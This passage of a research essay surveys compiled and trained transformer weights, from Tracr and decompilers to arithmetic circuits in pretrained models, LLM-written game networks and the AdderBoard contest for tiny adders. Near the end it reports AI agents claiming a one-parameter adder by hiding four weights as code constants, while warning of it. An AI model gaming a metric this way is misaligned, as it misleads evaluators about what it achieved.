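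But the trained networks' attention patterns matched the program on only one task, counting letters in a sequence that starts with a marker. On reversing, they matched partially. The second layer attended to the opposite end of the sequence, as in the program, but the first layer seemed to find the sequence's length differently.

Sorting is the most interesting exception. The RASP program needs two layers, yet transformers with one layer averaged 99.0%. They spread their attention fairly evenly over the sequence, which is enough to count how often each letter occurs, and each position can then compute its output from the counts. This shortcut relies on a small alphabet, whereas the RASP program can sort with an alphabet of any size.

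Weiss and colleagues then trained networks on three of the harder tasks, including sorting, with an extra reward for reproducing the program's attention patterns. All three exceeded 99% accuracy and learned patterns similar to the program's. Training can therefore produce weights that at least approximately follow a given program when the program is part of the training objective, though training on examples alone often produces a different solution.

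*Learning Transformer Programs* restricts the network instead of the objective. It describes a modified transformer that one can train on examples and then convert automatically into a readable program. Training does produce weights with a known program here, but only because the design rules out all other weights.

### Known programs in realistic weights

A common objection to compiled networks is that they look nothing like trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero and that none of its variables are in superposition. If compiled networks are this different, findings about the gap between a compiled network and its program might apply only to an artificial kind of network. Compiled networks might also be a poor test of interpretability methods, though most researchers use them for that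 purpose.

Thurnherr and Scheurer accept that Tracr's weights are simpler than any that training is likely to produce. They argue that a method that works on trained networks should also work on compiled ones, so a method's failure on a compiled network is informative even if its success isn't. On this view, compiled networks are suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. Lindner and colleagues are a little more cautious, because a method could conceivably rely on a feature that only trained networks have.

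Gupta and colleagues responded by training new networks to follow known programs. Of their 86 networks, 85 follow Tracr programs, 59 of which come from TracrBench, and the last follows a simplified version of a procedure that researchers had found in GPT-2.

The training relies on swapping parts of a computation between inputs. For example, if the running-fraction program runs on `xacx` but `is_x` is replaced with its values for `aacx` (0, 0, 0, 1), the output changes to 0, 0, 0, 1/4. Swapping the output of the new network's MLP layer meant to compute `is_x` should produce the same result, and training penalizes the network if it doesn't. A second penalty applies if swapping a part meant to have no role in the program changes the network's output. Gupta and colleagues found that without this second penalty, such parts still influenced the output.

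In the 16 Tracr-based networks evaluated in detail, swapping the output of an idle part changed at most 9% of the answers, and usually none. The weights also looked much more natural than those in Tracr's own networks. For the running-fraction program, the weights in one MLP matrix had nearly the same distribution as in a network trained only on examples, while Tracr's were almost all zero. When an automatic method for finding a network's important parts was run on these networks, it also behaved more like it does on ordinary networks than when it was run on Tracr's.

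The match with the program isn't perfect. When Gupta and colleagues set the output of idle parts to zero instead of swapping it, some of those parts mattered a great deal. In one network, zeroing a single idle part changed every answer. Zeroing is a crude test because it can put a network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Still, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that these results may mean the networks don't follow their programs entirely.

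These networks partly address the objection. They show that weights do not have to be sparse and tidy to implement a short program, so the gap is not peculiar to Tracr's layout. But the penalties specified which program the networks should follow, so these results do not show how often ordinary training would arrive at the same program.

The method also shows that a program only loosely determines the weights. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that each decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count duplicates. They then used the method of Gupta and colleagues to make 100 networks for each program, with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

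In Python, `len(set(t))==10` does the task in 15 characters, or 120 bits, so the same short program approximately describes the answers of all 600 networks. The six procedures can't be told apart from this program, but the networks' internal activity does contain information about which one each network uses. Sun and Toneva used this activity to score pairs of programs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for pairs whose networks were harder to distinguish. Pairs of different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of one sorting and one counting program scored 0.01.

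### Recovering the program from compiled weights

Since Tracr can produce any number of programs with matching weights, researchers have also trained neural networks to undo the compilation, taking a list of weights as input and producing a RASP program.

Baker generated about 900,000 random programs, compiled them, and trained a network with 774 million parameters on the results. The network predicted 73% of the symbols in new programs correctly, but got only about 0.4% of whole programs exactly right. It most often had difficulty with elementwise operations. Tracr merges operations that can run at the same time into a single MLP layer, and the network often failed to detect that a layer contained more than one operation.

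Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, had more success with programs of 5 to 12 lines. They trained on about 533,000 pairs and tested on 1,000 new programs. When their decompiler wrote out a whole program by itself, the results were:

| Result | Share of test programs |
|---|---|
| Valid program that compiles | 91% |
| Same behaviour as the original | 73% |
| Identical to the original | 26% |

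The difference between the last two rows is not necessarily a failing, because many programs have the same behaviour. For example, taking the absolute value of a count does nothing, since counts are never negative. Baker's figures include such harmless differences as errors, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. But random programs often behave very similarly, which makes 73% easier to reach than it would be for 1,000 programs that all did something different. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the training data, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs.

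The recovered programs are very short. Thurnherr and Riesen write each line as four symbols, with 32 options for each, so a whole program takes between 100 and 240 bits. But the decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. At that ratio, decompiling a model with a billion parameters would require a decompiler with a trillion.

The more basic limitation is that the decompiler learned only from Tracr's weights. As Baker notes, a fixed set of rules could also undo Tracr, but it would be of little use on a network trained in the usual way. Thurnherr and Riesen likewise warn that trained weights are dense and unstructured, and suggest compressed Tracr networks as a possible intermediate step. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) works directly on trained transformers and succeeds mostly with those that generalize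 to longer inputs.

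## Compiling interpreters, arithmetic circuits and game strategies into weights

Tracr compiles each program into its own network, which can run only that program. In 2026 researchers went beyond this in several ways. Percepta, an AI company, compiled an interpreter that runs whatever program it receives as input. Tanmay Sah, an independent researcher, added exact arithmetic to language models that others had trained. Language models also began to write the weights of small networks.

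### An interpreter inside a transformer

Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026) describe a computer inside a transformer that executes arbitrary C programs for millions of steps. A conventional compiler first turns the C code into WebAssembly, a low-level instruction language. The transformer receives these instructions as tokens and executes them in order, recording the results as new tokens. Percepta compiled the weights without training.

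The idea goes back at least to 2023, when Giannou, Rajput and colleagues published *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*. They placed a transformer with fixed weights in a loop, with an input that holds both the instructions and the memory. They showed that a constant number of layers can handle function calls, conditional branches and a program counter, which keeps track of the next instruction.

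At each step, an interpreter fetches an instruction, reads the values it needs, computes a result and stores it. MLP layers can compute the result. Attention fetches the instruction and reads the values, in both cases by finding the token that holds a given address.

austegard.com, in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, re-implemented Percepta's method and explains that it stores addresses as points on a parabola. A simple version gives address i the key (2i, −i²) and looks up address q with the query (q, 1). The score is then 2qi − i², which equals q² − (q − i)² and is highest when i = q. With q = 5, for example, addresses 3, 4, 5 and 6 score 21, 24, 25 and 24. Multiplying the scores by a large number gives address 5 nearly all the attention, so the head copies the value stored there.

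Programs also overwrite memory, but a transformer's old tokens stay in the sequence. One solution is to give each key's score a small bonus that grows with the key's position. If the bonus always stays below 1, the latest write to an address scores higher than earlier writes to it, while writes to neighbouring addresses still score lower.

Keys with only two numbers can also be searched quickly. They are points in a plane, and the highest-scoring one is always a corner of their convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around them. The corners are ordered around the outline, so software can find the right one by repeatedly halving the range. With a million stored tokens this takes about 20 comparisons, while ordinary attention compares the query with all million keys. This search is part of the software that runs the network, not the weights.

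According to *The internalization of computation*, Percepta's transformer has seven layers, a 36-dimensional residual stream and 18 attention heads. If each layer has the usual four 36-by-36 attention matrices, these contain 36,288 weights, or about 1.16 million bits at 32 bits per weight. The MLP layers and token tables add to that.

Those weights stay the same whether the network is sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, because the program is in the input. For any one program, the difference in size between the weights and the program is therefore mostly the size of the interpreter, which corresponds to the additive constant in Kolmogorov complexity. If a thousand programs share the network, the attention weights amount to only about 1,160 bits per program, whereas Tracr would need a thousand separate networks.

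The network can run any program, so the short program to compare it with is an interpreter. A small interpreter with 40 instructions, at 50 characters each, would take 16,000 bits. The attention weights alone take about 70 times as many bits.

### Processors and story generators inside language models

Several projects have put processors into models that can hold a conversation, which Percepta's network can't. Agrawal (2026), in *Qwenputer*, compiled a RISC-V processor (a widely used design with a small instruction set) into Qwen 3.5 4B, an Alibaba language model with about four billion parameters. Some of Qwen's layers keep a running memory instead of looking back at every earlier token, and the processor uses them as its RAM. It runs C and MicroPython programs, and Qwen can use it for multiplications that need an exact answer. In *nesformer*, dbreunig compiled the processor of the NES,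 a 1980s games console, into a Qwen3.5 model.

Running programs this way is slow. In *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026), a small story-writing model runs as a C program on another processor compiled into Qwen, and each character of the story takes about 25,000 Qwen tokens. *LM²* also compiles a story generator directly into 40 added layers, so that each character takes one token. The direct version needs new weights for each generator, while the processor can run any generator that fits in its memory.

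They had to train a new generator for this, because Qwen's 16-bit number format, bfloat16, can represent every whole number exactly only up to 256. The new generator's weights are all small integers, and each of its hidden neurons is either on or off. It predicts worse than the generator that ran on the processor, at 1.145 bits per character against 0.894. These restrictions probably contributed to the gap, but the two generators also differ in design.

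In this case the source program is a long list of learned numbers. The generator has 5.7 million non-zero weights, and its tables would fit in roughly 40 million bits. The merged model takes 18.1 gigabytes, or 145 billion bits. Qwen's own 0.8 billion parameters account for only about 13 billion of those bits. Much of the rest is zeros that merging adds to Qwen's matrices to match the wider stream.

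### Six-digit arithmetic in a pretrained model

Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, compiled a calculator for addition, subtraction and multiplication into two pretrained models. The circuit reads a problem from the text, writes the answer as ordinary tokens and then lets the model continue its sentence. Building it required no training examples, and it runs without outside software.

In IBM's Granite 4.2, which has about three billion parameters, the circuit has between 1.07 and 1.33 million non-zero weights. The model answered 99.17% of 1,200 test problems correctly with 16-bit numbers, and all of them with 32-bit numbers in the circuit. The version for Qwen 3.5 4B has 2.25 to 2.39 million non-zero weights and made no errors in either format. For comparison, Sah fine-tuned both models on 12,800 worked examples, after which they scored 42.2% and 61.7%.

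The numbers can be positive or negative and have up to six digits. In multiplication, the two factors can have at most seven digits in total, so the circuit can compute 1,234 × 567 but not the product of two six-digit numbers.

For numbers a and b and an operation o, a Python program for the same answers is `{'+':a+b,'-':a-b,'*':a*b}[o]`, with 28 characters.

| Description | Bits |
|---|---|
| Table of answers, addition and subtraction only | 175 trillion |
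| Non-zero weights in Granite, at 16 bits each | 17 to 21 million |
| Python expression | 224 |

The weights are some 76,000 to 95,000 times as long as the program, close to the ratio for the trained modular addition network. But this circuit does compress its task, since it is millions of times shorter than its table of answers, whereas the modular addition network's weights were longer than that network's table. The circuit's length beyond the 224 bits comes largely from the model it has to work inside.

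### Why the host makes the circuit long

The first difficulty is normalization, in which the host model divides the residual stream vector by its typical size before each layer. A stored 7 therefore reaches the layer as 7λ, where λ depends on everything else in the stream and can vary by a factor of more than 250. Tracr avoids the problem because its networks don't normalize.

Sah's circuit carries a reference value of 1 alongside the numbers it stores. A stored 7 and its reference might be rescaled to 0.7 and 0.1, or to 14 and 2, but their ratio is always 7. To recover the 7, the circuit has to divide, which no component of a transformer does directly.

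It does this with a row of MLP neurons. Suppose the reference arrives as r and the digit as v. A neuron with scale s outputs SiLU(−sr) × (−sv), where SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)) is a smooth relative of ReLU. Writing t for sr, this equals

(v/r) × t²/(1 + e^t).

The first factor is the digit. The second follows a curve that rises and then falls as t grows. If each neuron's scale is a fixed multiple of the previous one, a change in λ shifts all the neurons along the curve together, and the sum of their outputs barely changes. Multiplying that sum by a known constant gives v/r.

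Sah makes each scale about 1.73 times the one before, which keeps the error from the gaps between scales below 0.001%. Covering the whole range takes a sum of up to 39 neurons. A division, which is a single character in Python, can therefore require dozens of neurons, each with several weights.

To carry a digit, the circuit also has to detect whether a column's total z has reached 10. In a network with biases (added constants), two neurons can do this by computing ReLU(z − 9) − ReLU(z − 10), which is 0 for whole numbers up to 9 and 1 from 10 upwards. But the host's MLP layers have no biases, and Sah proves that one such layer can't make the decision reliably at every scale because its output approaches zero as λ shrinks. The circuit therefore uses two layers for it.

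Rounding can also produce wrong carries. Column totals in multiplication can reach 81, and between 64 and 128 the 16-bit format can store only multiples of one half. A carry is correct if the accumulated error stays below one half. Sah proves that with 32-bit numbers this error is at most 0.15 for totals up to 81. With 16-bit numbers, the proof guarantees correct carries only for totals up to 28, though errors were rare in practice.

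The circuit's task depends partly on how the model tokenizes numbers. Qwen uses one token per digit, so 123456 is six tokens. Granite puts up to three digits in a token, so its circuit has to split the groups into digits, add them and choose answer tokens that also contain groups of digits. In both models, the circuit must also combine digits from different positions. With ordinary weights, the way Granite's attention heads encode distance leaves distant tokens with at least 61% of the highest score. Sah had to design weights that make a head attend to its own position when there is nothing to fetch from other positions.

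Finally, the circuit needs space to store its values. The host already uses every direction of its residual stream to some extent, and clearing space for the circuit damaged either the arithmetic or the host's language ability. Sah therefore widened the stream, by 1,140 dimensions in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen. Written out in full, Granite's widened matrices have 7.23 billion parameters, but a file with just the circuit takes 15.2 megabytes.

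As with Tracr, a fixed procedure generates the weights. Sah's compiler needs only the host's weights, information about its tokenizer and a few measurements of the typical size of its vectors. Given the host, the circuit's weights therefore have a description no longer than the compiler and its settings. Transformers built only for ten-digit addition, whose designers can choose the number format and layout, use far fewer weights.

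### Game players written by a language model

Percepta and Sah used compilers with fixed rules. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues instead had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, write weights directly. For three simple video games, Astra received the rules and source code and returned every weight of a game-playing network in a single reply, with no tools, training or practice games.

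These are small feedforward networks, not transformers. They have no attention and map the state of the board directly to a move. The network for Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into bricks, has 20,486 weights. That count is consistent with 600 inputs (six for each square of a 10-by-10 board), two hidden layers of 32 neurons and six possible moves.

Astra's Breakout network averaged 517.4 over 1,000 games. A network of the same design scored 25.3 after 500 million steps of training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The trained networks did better in the other two games, scoring 55.2 against 53.2 in Asterix and 88.9 against 53.1 in Seaquest.

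A team at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment within days. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) report Breakout scores of 514, 550 and 307 for three new networks. They also say the PPO baseline is probably weak, since a tuned version scored about 679 in another study, though possibly under different conditions.

Astra might have been recalling a network from its training data, so the team invented two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. A network written for ordinary Breakout scored almost nothing on either. The networks Astra wrote for the new versions averaged 515 on both.

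*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) argues that Astra had designed an algorithm and then compiled it into weights, and that the obvious missing comparison was with the same strategy written as ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues made that comparison and found that, for every model they tested, the Python programs scored higher than the networks. Models could also write good programs before they could produce good networks. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31. Astra came out in September, and its networks scored half to two thirds as much as its programs.

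Results from other tasks support the same conclusion. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) asked the newer Claude Opus 5.5 to write networks for five control tasks and games, and to repair two trained networks that were failing. Every resulting network implements a controller found in textbooks.

Astra's strategies for larger networks were also hand-designed. Maier reports that Astra used a Python sandbox to write a network for 9-by-9 Go that tracks features such as liberties (the empty points next to a group of stones). The network has 1,480,274 weights, or 47 million bits. Without any test runs, it won 54 to 55% of games against two small PPO networks.

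Language models can also make large weight edits that have short descriptions. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often repeats itself until it runs out of space. After running the model on a limited number of practice problems, Astra changed 131,072 weights, and the score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit subtracts multiples of one direction, a list of 1,024 numbers, from 128 columns of weights. The direction and one multiplier per column, 1,152 numbers in total, are enough to describe the edit. In Kundu's replication, Claude obtained a similar gain by changing the model's output layer instead, so different edits can fix the same fault.

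*Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes small modules, such as a calculator or a mistake detector, that AI agents write and attach to a language model without changing its original weights. The model behaves exactly as before until one of the modules switches on.

### Turning the Breakout network back into code

Only 815 of the Breakout network's 20,486 weights are non-zero, and only six of its 32 first-layer neurons do anything. At 32 bits each, all the weights take 655,552 bits and the non-zero ones take 26,080. Recording the positions of the non-zero weights adds about 4,900 bits, for a total of about 31,000, less than a twentieth of the original length.

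To find the program behind these weights, Goworek and colleagues gave them to Claude Opus 5.5 and, separately, to Astra, along with the game's rules and source code. The models could use Python to analyse the weights but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Opus took about six minutes and Astra about four.

Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and averaged 502.9 points over 1,000 games, the same as the network. Both also show the same mechanism, in which the network ignores the bricks and uses two neurons to track the ball's direction. Another four neurons compute where the ball will come down, allowing for any bounces off the side walls, and the second layer moves the paddle to that spot.

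The central calculation, which predicts where the ball will land, takes only 19 characters, or 152 bits. On an idealized board with columns 0 to 9, the ball moves one column sideways for each row it falls and turns back at the walls. If it is in column x with h rows left to fall, and d is 1 when it moves right and −1 when it moves left, it lands in column `9-abs(9-(x+d*h)%18)`. For example, a ball moving right from column 7 with five rows left passes through columns 8, 9, 8 and 7 and lands in column 6. A program that matches the real network is longer because it also has to read the board, choose a move and reproduce any quirks of the network.

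Whether a recovered program matches its network again depends on the inputs considered. Many of the weights in Astra's network are in the hundreds, so the neurons that decide the move are always fully on or fully off, and the recovered programs match the network even on boards that could never occur in the game. The Breakout network that Opus 5.5 wrote has weights of only ±3 at the stage that decides the move, and it can be translated exactly into rules only for boards that can occur in play.

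The two models could also decompile weak networks. Their programs for a network that scored 14 and one that scored 1 matched the networks in every state tested, including the mistakes, so the programs describe what each network does and not just good play.

Trained networks look very different. Nearly all the weights in a PPO-trained Breakout player are non-zero. Their median size is 0.08 and the largest is below 9, compared with a median of 10 and a maximum of 1,000 in Astra's network. Dense weights make a short program much harder to find, but they don't rule one out, since the modular addition networks are dense too.

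When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and gave Astra the weights, it reliably recovered where objects appear on the board, though a simple heatmap of the first layer shows much of the same information. Astra mostly failed to recover how the games work. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it identified the nine holes but incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. The player has to stand still to whack them.

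Image classifiers caused similar problems. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of trained networks with about 125,000 parameters and no way to run them. Claude described the first and last layers fairly accurately but showed no sign of tracing the computation between them. In a network trained on satellite photos, one feature responds most strongly to trees, and Claude labelled the output that this feature favours as "frog". The successful decompilations so far therefore have the same limitation as the neural networks trained to decompile Tracr's output, because they worked on weights that someone had written from a plan.

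### Handwritten digits

The rules of Breakout almost determine how to play it well, and a model can work out a strategy from the game's source code. Nobody knows a similarly short rule for recognizing handwritten digits. What counts as a 9 depends on how people write, so some of the information has to come from examples of handwriting.

Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a digit classifier under the same conditions as the game players, in one reply and without seeing any images. The network again has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, but it has 784 inputs, one per pixel, and ten outputs. Over three attempts, accuracy averaged 49.6%, compared with 96.7% for a network of the same design trained on 60,000 images. Even a method that compares each image with the average image of each digit reached 82%.

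Astra's networks still did far better than guessing. Their first layer detects strokes, bars and enclosed loops, and the second layer compares these features with several hand-drawn versions of each digit. The networks recognized 74 to 86% of the zeros and ones but only 17 to 23% of the nines.

The length of the data needed to correct each classifier's errors shows how much information about digits the classifier contains. The figures below are for the 10,000 test images and exclude the length of the classifier itself.

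| Method | Accuracy | Correction bits per image |
|---|---|---|
| List of the correct labels | none | 3.32 |
| Networks written by Astra | 49.6% | 2.60 |
| Average image of each digit | 82.0% | 1.25 |
| Trained network | 96.7% | 0.31 |

The more accurate methods need longer descriptions. Ten average images contain 7,840 pixel values, or 62,720 bits at eight bits each, so this method becomes shorter than a list of labels only after about 30,000 images. The trained network has 26,506 weights. With 32 bits per weight, it becomes shorter than the list only after about 280,000 images, though compressing the weights would lower that number.

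The contrast with Breakout is somewhat unfair, because Astra had no images and could not improve its work. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 up to 50 attempts at setting the 5,994 weights of a small image network. Claude could not use fitting or automated search, but after each attempt it saw how often the network confused one digit with another. Three runs reached 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% accuracy on new images.

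In each run, the language model started with hand-drawn templates and then built a classifier from measurements. It used between 22 and 27 of its 50 attempts to measure something about the training images. So a language model can write a fairly good digit classifier without conventional training, but it needs information from the images.

This suggests that an accurate program for tasks like digit recognition may have to include many numbers that come from data, though a shorter program could still be found later. Failure to write a good network in one reply is only weak evidence that no short program exists, because one may exist but be hard to find.

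A short program can produce many weights if it also has data to compute them from. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim had a language model write code that fills over 97% of another language model's stored bytes without training. The code builds tables of statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text, and the tables take up 7.96 gibibytes, or 68 billion bits. Anyone who has the text needs only the code to rebuild the tables, but a complete description of them would have to include the text or the statistics taken from it.

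## The smallest transformer that adds ten-digit numbers

A transformer built only for addition can be far smaller than the calculator that Sah compiled into Granite. Since early 2026, people have competed in a public contest called AdderBoard to build the smallest transformer that adds ten-digit numbers. Some train their networks and others set the weights by hand, so one can compare trained and hand-set weights on the same function.

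### The contest and its records

Papailiopoulos runs the contest. An entry must correctly add two whole numbers from 0 to 9,999,999,999 for at least 99% of 10,000 random pairs. It must use self-attention and write the sum one digit at a time, reading each digit back in before predicting the next. The code that runs the network must be generic enough to work with different weights on a different task. Code that pairs up digits or passes a carry from one step to the next breaks this rule, because Python would then be doing the addition. Entrants may choose the input format, and many write the lowest digit first.

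There are 10^20 possible pairs, so a table of answers would take about 3.4 × 10^21 bits, and every working entry is far shorter than that. But the test covers only a tiny sample of the pairs, and a network can pass it without adding correctly in general. Sums are difficult when a carry travels through many digits, as in 99,999 + 1, and these are rare among random pairs. A network that computed each carry from only the three pairs of digits below it would get about 99.7% of sums right and pass.

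With two pairs, accuracy on whole sums is about 96%, which is too low to pass. Liu estimates 99.5% for a design of this kind in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, but that is roughly the accuracy per digit, and a sum has up to 11 digits, all of which must be correct.

The contest grew out of an experiment in which Papailiopoulos gave two coding agents the same prompt. Claude Code trained a network with 6,080 parameters, and Codex trained one with 1,644. In March 2026, *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) described a trained network with 57 parameters. The April 2026 leaderboard did not include that network. The smallest trained entry on the leaderboard had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-set entry had 10, though only a month earlier *MicroAdder* had given 36 to 40 as the range for hand-set networks. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported a hand-set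 network with five parameters. The previous record was 10, or six if one accepts a disputed entry.

### Adding with five weights

An AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 designed Ganesan's network from the contest rules in eight minutes. The network has one attention layer with two heads. Its input is the ten digits of the first number, lowest first, then a zero, the ten digits of the second number, another zero, and the output digits written so far. Digits in the same column of the sum are therefore always 11 places apart. The network computes each output digit in four steps:

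1. **Align the digits.** The positional encoding is a wave that repeats every 11 places, so all the digits in a column have the same phase. A head that attends to one phase picks out one column.
2. **Add them.** The first head attends to the next phase, where it finds the two digits to add. Attention produces their average, and multiplying by 2 gives their sum.
3. **Detect the carry.** The second head attends to the current phase, which is the column just completed. Its output is (s − o)/3, where s is the sum of that column's two input digits and o is the output digit. If the column produced a carry, s − o is 10, or 9 if the column also received one. If not, it is 0 or −1. A sigmoid, which acts as a smooth switch, turns on when the head's output exceeds 1.5.
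4. **Read out the digit.** Each candidate digit k gets the score cos(2π(sum + carry − k)/10), which is highest for the right digit.

For example, the network adds 58 and 67 as follows:

| Column | Input digits | Sum | Second head | Carry received | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8 and 7 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Tens | 5 and 6 | 11 | (15 − 5)/3 = 3.33 | 1 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 0 and 0 | 0 | (11 − 2)/3 = 3 | 1 | 1 |
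| Thousands | 0 and 0 | 0 | (0 − 1)/3 = −0.33 | 0 | 0 |

For the ones column, the second head reads only the two zeros that follow the numbers, so no carry comes in. The network recomputes each carry from the digit it has just written instead of storing it.

The score in the last step is the clock formula from modular addition, with a modulus of 10 and a single frequency. One frequency is enough because ten points on a circle are much farther apart than 113 points would be. The correct digit scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.81.

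The five weights are the angle per digit (2π/10), the sharpness of attention (60), the multiplier in step 2, and the steepness (30) and threshold of the switch. In each of three tests, the network added 10,000 random pairs and ten edge cases without error.

Other hand-set networks use quite different algorithms. Litzenberger, in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, describes one with 36 parameters that writes the highest digit first and needs no carries. It multiplies each input digit by its power of ten and adds the results, counting the digits it has already written as negative. It then picks the digit that best fits the remainder. For 58 + 67, it starts with 125, writes 1 for the hundreds, and has 25 left.

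### How the trained networks shrank

Zarechnev started from another entrant's network with 242 parameters and cut it down in twelve steps, checking after each one that the network still got all 10,010 test sums right. Most of the savings came from a few techniques:

- **Formulas in place of tables.** The network places the ten digits at equal intervals along an arc of a circle. Three learned numbers define the arc, where a table of two coordinates per digit would need 20.
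- **Low rank.** The attention output matrix is the product of a column of five numbers and a row of five, so it takes 10 parameters, not 25.
- **Tied matrices.** Queries and keys share a matrix, and one extra parameter rotates the queries relative to the keys. Another matrix, with 10 weights, does three jobs. It produces the attention values, serves as the second MLP matrix and helps compute the logits.
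- **Fixed positions.** The positional encoding is a fixed wave with a slight upward slope, and the network learns nothing about it.

Using one matrix in three places cut the parameter count from 67 to 57 and apparently also changed the algorithm. Zarechnev reports that the network now passes carries through the digits it has already output, as Ganesan's does.

Several of these reductions had failed in larger networks. For example, a rank-one output matrix lowered accuracy to 0.08% when the residual stream had six dimensions, but worked when it had five. A failed attempt to remove a parameter is therefore weak evidence that the task needs it.

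Small networks are also hard to train. Zarechnev's training begins with short numbers and includes many more long carries than random pairs would. At first, the training program cut back on these extra carries whenever accuracy rose, which made accuracy fall again, and only about one random start in ten succeeded. When Zarechnev began with more of them and phased them out on a fixed schedule, a 74-parameter network succeeded in all three starts. Zarechnev calls this a 100% success rate, but a method that works half the time would also succeed three times in a row one time in eight. For the 57-parameter network, Zarechnev lists a single random seed known to work, so its success rate is unclear. Training it takes about five minutes on one graphics processor.

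### What the parameter count leaves out

AdderBoard counts only unique parameters, so weights that share a value by design count once. It doesn't count fixed sinusoidal positional encodings or the architecture, no matter how closely the designer has fitted the architecture to addition.

The reported size of Litzenberger's network depends heavily on how parameters are counted. The 36-parameter network has 95 non-zero weights, but the count of 36 leaves out identity matrices. Reusing part of the embedding table would bring the count to 28. A later version in the *TinyAdder* code has nine parameters, which is described there as "pushing the rules". It counts each distinct number once and generates some of the weights with a function that lists consecutive integers.

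When weights share values, a description of the model must still specify which value each weight takes. For 95 weights with nine distinct values, this requires about 301 bits (95 × log₂ 9), which the parameter count does not include.

The parameter count also doesn't reflect the precision of each parameter. Litzenberger's network holds the whole sum in one number, which requires at least 11 decimal digits. The usual 32-bit format has about seven, so the network runs in 64-bit precision. Its 36 parameters therefore take 2,304 bits, more than the 1,824 bits for the 57 parameters of Zarechnev's trained network at 32 bits each.

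A similar contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, closes some of these loopholes by counting frozen parameters and most other stored numbers as well as learned ones. Zarechnev's network has ten frozen numbers that describe positions, so under this rule it would have 67 parameters if the code stored all ten. Tied weights still count only once, and the audit Paradigm describes would miss a number written directly into the code.

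Ganesan's agents found that last loophole in two and a half minutes. They had produced the five-parameter network in an earlier session, and now they reported a network with one parameter. They had turned the other four weights into constants in the Python code without changing what the network computed. The agents warned that a reviewer might see these constants as hidden weights, and under Ganesan's stricter count the network still had five parameters.

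### Five weights in bits

At 32 bits each, Ganesan's five weights take 160 bits. A schoolbook addition program is longer. This one takes two lists of digits, a and b, with the lowest digit first:

```
c=0;o=[]
for x,y in zip(a,b):c+=x+y;o+=[c%10];c//=10
o+=[c]
```

The program has 59 characters, or 472 bits, and the five weights are only a third as long. The description gap therefore appears negative when only the weights are counted, but they are useless without a description of the network. For the modular addition network, a general-purpose transformer simulator could supply that description, and it was short compared with the 7 million bits of weights. Here the architecture is specific to the task and contains most of the information.

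A fairer estimate includes the whole computation. The following Python code performs the same steps as Ganesan's network and assumes numpy's functions are already imported. It stores output digits as negative numbers, so step 3 has a minus sign.

```
w=pi/5;t=a+[0]+b+[0]
def h(d):p=exp(60*cos(2*pi*(arange(1-len(t),1)-d)/11));return w*p@t/sum(p)
for i in range(11):t+=[-argmax(cos(2*h(1)+w/(1+exp(30*(1.5*w-h(0))))-w*arange(10)))]
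```

This program has 180 characters, or 1,440 bits, about three times as many as the schoolbook program. The five weights (`pi/5`, `60`, `2`, `30` and `1.5`) take up only 12 of them. The rest specifies things the contest doesn't count, such as the period of 11, which column each head attends to, and the use of the same angle for reading digits in and out.

The difference of 968 bits is small enough that using another programming language could change it considerably. It still shows that the five parameters alone do not describe addition. The schoolbook program is also more general because it adds numbers of any length, while the network's period has to match the number of digits.

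### What the difference between hand-set and trained networks measures

Zarechnev compares the 57-parameter network with hand-set ones of 36 to 40 parameters and attributes the ratio of 1.43 to training having to start without the solution. Ganesan's five-parameter network later raised the ratio to more than 11, although the task and the trained network were the same. Better designs and training schedules had already reduced the smallest trained network from 1,644 parameters to 57 within a few weeks. All these counts are upper limits on the number of parameters addition needs, and the gap between trained and hand-set networks depends on what people and training methods have found so far.

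The hand-set and trained networks also have different architectures, so the ratio mixes the effect of architecture with the effect of how the weights were set. Training each hand-set design from random weights would separate the two. Litzenberger doubts that training could find the weights of the 36-parameter network, partly because its very large logits would make training unstable and partly because almost nobody trains in 64-bit precision.

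Liu's work comes closer to comparing hand-set and trained networks within one design. Liu replaced attention with short convolutions, which combine each digit with its neighbours using fixed weights, and estimated that about ten hand-set parameters would suffice. By the calculation above, that version would get only about 96% of whole sums right. The network Liu trained has 181 parameters. Its first layer learned weights in a ratio of roughly 1:10:100, as in the hand-set design, but Liu explains that such uneven weights are hard to learn and that some neurons can stop responding during training, so a trained network needs extra neurons. As with the parity transformers, smaller solutions may exist that training from a random start rarely reaches.

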